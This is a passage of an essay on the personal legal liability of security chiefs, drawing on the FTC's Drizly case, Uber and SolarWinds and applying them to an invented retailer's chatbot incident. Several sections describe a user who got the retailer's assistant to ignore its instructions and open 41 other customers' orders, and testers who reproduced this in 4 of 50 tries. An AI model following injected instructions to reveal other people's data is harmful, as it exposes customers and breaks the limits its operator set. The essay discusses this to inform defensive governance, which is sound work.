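Drizly ran an online marketplace for alcohol deliveries. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC* (2023), the company gave an executive access to its code for a one-day event in April 2018 and never took it away. His account had a seven-character password that he also used elsewhere. In July 2020 an intruder got into the account, found keys to the live database in the code and took the records of about 2.5 million customers. Drizly learned of the theft from news and social media reports.

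The FTC acted against Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, as well as the company. It alleged that Rellas had hired senior executives for finance, legal, marketing, human resources and other functions but none for security. Drizly had also had a warning in 2018, when an employee posted the same kind of keys publicly and outsiders used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The FTC also pointed out that its 2018 complaint against Uber had described similar failures. On that reasoning, a published case about another company also counts as a warning.

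Rellas and Drizly settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC says Rellas must set up a security programme at any future company that collects data on more than 25,000 people if he is its majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. JD Supra reports that the restrictions last ten years.

All four commissioners voted for the order, but Christine Wilson objected to naming Rellas. CyberScoop reports that she expected chief executives of most large companies to have "little to no involvement with, and no direct knowledge of" the practices at issue. Her objection is fair for a company with a hundred thousand employees, but it applies less well to Drizly, which had about 360 and nobody in charge of security between Rellas and the engineers.

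### What the cases imply for a chatbot incident

Uber, SolarWinds and Drizly all suffered a breach, but in each case the authorities pursued an individual over more than the breach itself. Sullivan of Uber concealed a theft from an agency that was investigating the company. The SEC accused Brown of SolarWinds over a public description of the company's security that it said was false. Rellas of Drizly had a warning and, according to the FTC, put nobody in charge of acting on it.

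The FTC's first charge against Drizly doesn't fit the pattern, because it alleged unreasonably poor security, which requires no lie. The FTC charged Drizly separately over its privacy policy. There are also only three cases, and the authorities probably chose them because the facts looked bad. None of them involves a chatbot. The table gives the author's view of how these cases would apply to the invented retailer's CISO.

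| What the CISO does | Closest case | Personal legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reports possible misuse of order lookup within a day, says how many days of records staff have checked, and corrects the account when an analyst finds that one user opened 41 orders | None | Low, although the company may have to notify customers |
| Knows that no software limits which orders the assistant can open, but leaves a web page in place that says customers can see only their own | SolarWinds | Real, and higher if the retailer is listed |
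| Lets a tester's finding lapse with no repair and no written acceptance, after which a stranger uses the same weakness | Drizly | Moderate, and shared with whoever refused the money or the engineers |
| Pays the user to stay silent and files the payment as research while a regulator is asking about the retailer's chatbots | Uber | Severe |

Overstating the chatbot's security on a web page is the easiest of these mistakes to make. Marketing staff write such pages, often copying a vendor's claims, and the chatbot may change within weeks. "Our assistant is protected against prompt injection" is risky because readers will think the attack can't work. "Our order system checks that you are signed in before it shows an order" is narrower and easy to verify. The retailer's CISO should approve every public claim about the chatbot's security and review it again whenever the vendor changes the model.

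Statements to regulators need the same care, and earlier ones may need correcting. If the retailer has told a data protection authority that the assistant can open only the signed-in customer's orders, the 41 lookups show that statement is false. The general counsel then has to consider correcting it, even if nobody has asked. Much of Sullivan's trouble came from leaving old statements uncorrected and adding new ones.

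Paying outsiders who report flaws is normal, and someone who extracts a system prompt may well ask for a reward. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether a bug bounty programme can authorise access in advance, so the retailer should publish its rules before anyone starts testing. It should pay only for work that follows them, and have the general counsel approve any confidentiality agreement, which should state accurately what the person saw.

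A CISO may also misjudge whether a crime has occurred. Uber's hackers used stolen keys to open private servers, which the court called a typical violation of the US computer crime law. The person who opened 41 orders signed in with a genuine password and got the assistant to ignore its instructions. It is far less clear whether that is the same crime, and a CISO who decides alone that it isn't may later have to explain why nobody told the police.

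### Records, indemnity and insurance

The cheapest protection for a CISO is a written warning that reaches someone who can act on it. If testers had found the retailer's order lookup weakness before anyone exploited it, the CISO might have written this:

> *To the head of customer service, copied to the CIO and the general counsel.* Testers opened another customer's order through the assistant in 4 of 50 tries. Only the assistant's written instructions prevent this, and they don't always work. I recommend switching order lookup off until the order system checks who is asking, which the engineers say will take four weeks. If you prefer to keep it on, I need your signature on the attached risk acceptance by Friday. We estimate an average loss of $1.2 million a year, which is within the board's limit, so the decision is yours. I will report it in my next memo to the audit committee either way.

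The message records what the CISO knew, what the CISO advised and whose decision it was. A signed acceptance doesn't excuse a CISO who gave the business owner a wrong or softened description of the risk.

Records can also be used against a CISO. The Ninth Circuit cited evidence that Sullivan and his team knew how bad the breach would look to an agency that had recently questioned him under oath about encryption. The FTC used Drizly's 2018 incident as proof that the company had been on notice. A file of warnings therefore protects a CISO who followed up on them, but becomes evidence against one who didn't. The promise to tell the audit committee, in the last line of the message, matters as much as the warning.

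The CISO's employment contract should include the powers to stop a chatbot and to call the audit committee's chair, and the right to refuse to approve a statement the CISO believes is false. Severance pay also helps, because a CISO who can afford to be dismissed finds it easier to deliver bad news.

Indemnity is the company's promise to pay an executive's legal costs and, within limits, any settlement. Delaware law allows it for officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. The CISO should check whether the company *must* pay or merely *may*, whether it pays legal costs during the case, and whether the promise continues after the CISO leaves. Brown's case lasted two years before the SEC dropped it, and few people could fund a defence that long themselves.

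Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when the company can't or isn't allowed to. Having "chief" in a job title may not be enough to be covered. Some policies define an officer as someone the board has formally appointed, which many CISOs are not, so the retailer's broker should confirm in writing that the CISO is covered. The policy usually stops paying if a court finds that the person committed fraud or a deliberate crime. One insurer has drafted a broad AI exclusion for these policies that could also remove cover for a chatbot case.

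A CISO needs a separate lawyer when their interests begin to diverge from the company's, because the general counsel works for the company and may have to tell the board things the CISO said in confidence.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 94 percent of the organisations in Fastly's survey were changing their policies on CISO liability. Some changes give CISOs clearer roles, more support or more time with the board. Others add legal cover and disclosure procedures, which are useful, according to the op-ed, but will not patch a system. If the retailer had spent $50,000 on better insurance for its CISO, order lookup would have stayed as open as before.

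### Does liability make CISOs less candid?

Many security professionals worry that punishing individuals will make them write less down. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC compared the company's public statement with its internal documents, so franker documents made the SEC's case look stronger. A CISO who wants to avoid that risk will deliver criticism by phone or ask for a softer word than "severe". The engineers who could fix the problem may then never see the warning, and the next CISO won't know that it existed.

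Well-meaning lawyers can add to the effect. A general counsel who expects a lawsuit may want test reports to go through the legal department, hoping to keep them confidential in court. If the report on the retailer's assistant then goes to three lawyers and no engineers, the chatbot doesn't get fixed.

The law gives a CISO little reason to water down an internal warning, provided that somebody deals with it. Sullivan's crime was concealment, and the Ninth Circuit wrote that the verdict "underscores the importance of transparency even in failure situations". The surviving claims against Brown concerned the company's public statements, and if one of those contradicts an internal warning, the remedy is to correct the public statement. Rellas would have been better off if someone at Drizly had written an alarming memo in 2018 and he had acted on it.

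CISOs' fears don't closely match the legal advice they get, though. They remember that Sullivan stood trial and that the SEC pursued Brown, but may not remember which claims the judge threw out. Surveys can't settle how much this fear affects what CISOs report. Splunk's 78 percent measures worry, not what worried people leave out of their reports. CISOs told Lowry and colleagues that many of their peers filter board reports to protect their own or their superiors' image. Their peers would probably do this even without the threat of prosecution.

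Boards have more influence over this than courts do, because the company decides the CISO's pay and dismissal. If the retailer cuts its CISO's bonus whenever recorded incidents rise, the CISO loses money by looking for them. The audit committee could instead base part of the bonus on how quickly staff notice a planted fault and how long severe findings stay unresolved. It could also agree that no executive may dismiss the CISO within a year of a serious written warning from the CISO unless the committee has read the warning and heard from the CISO in private.
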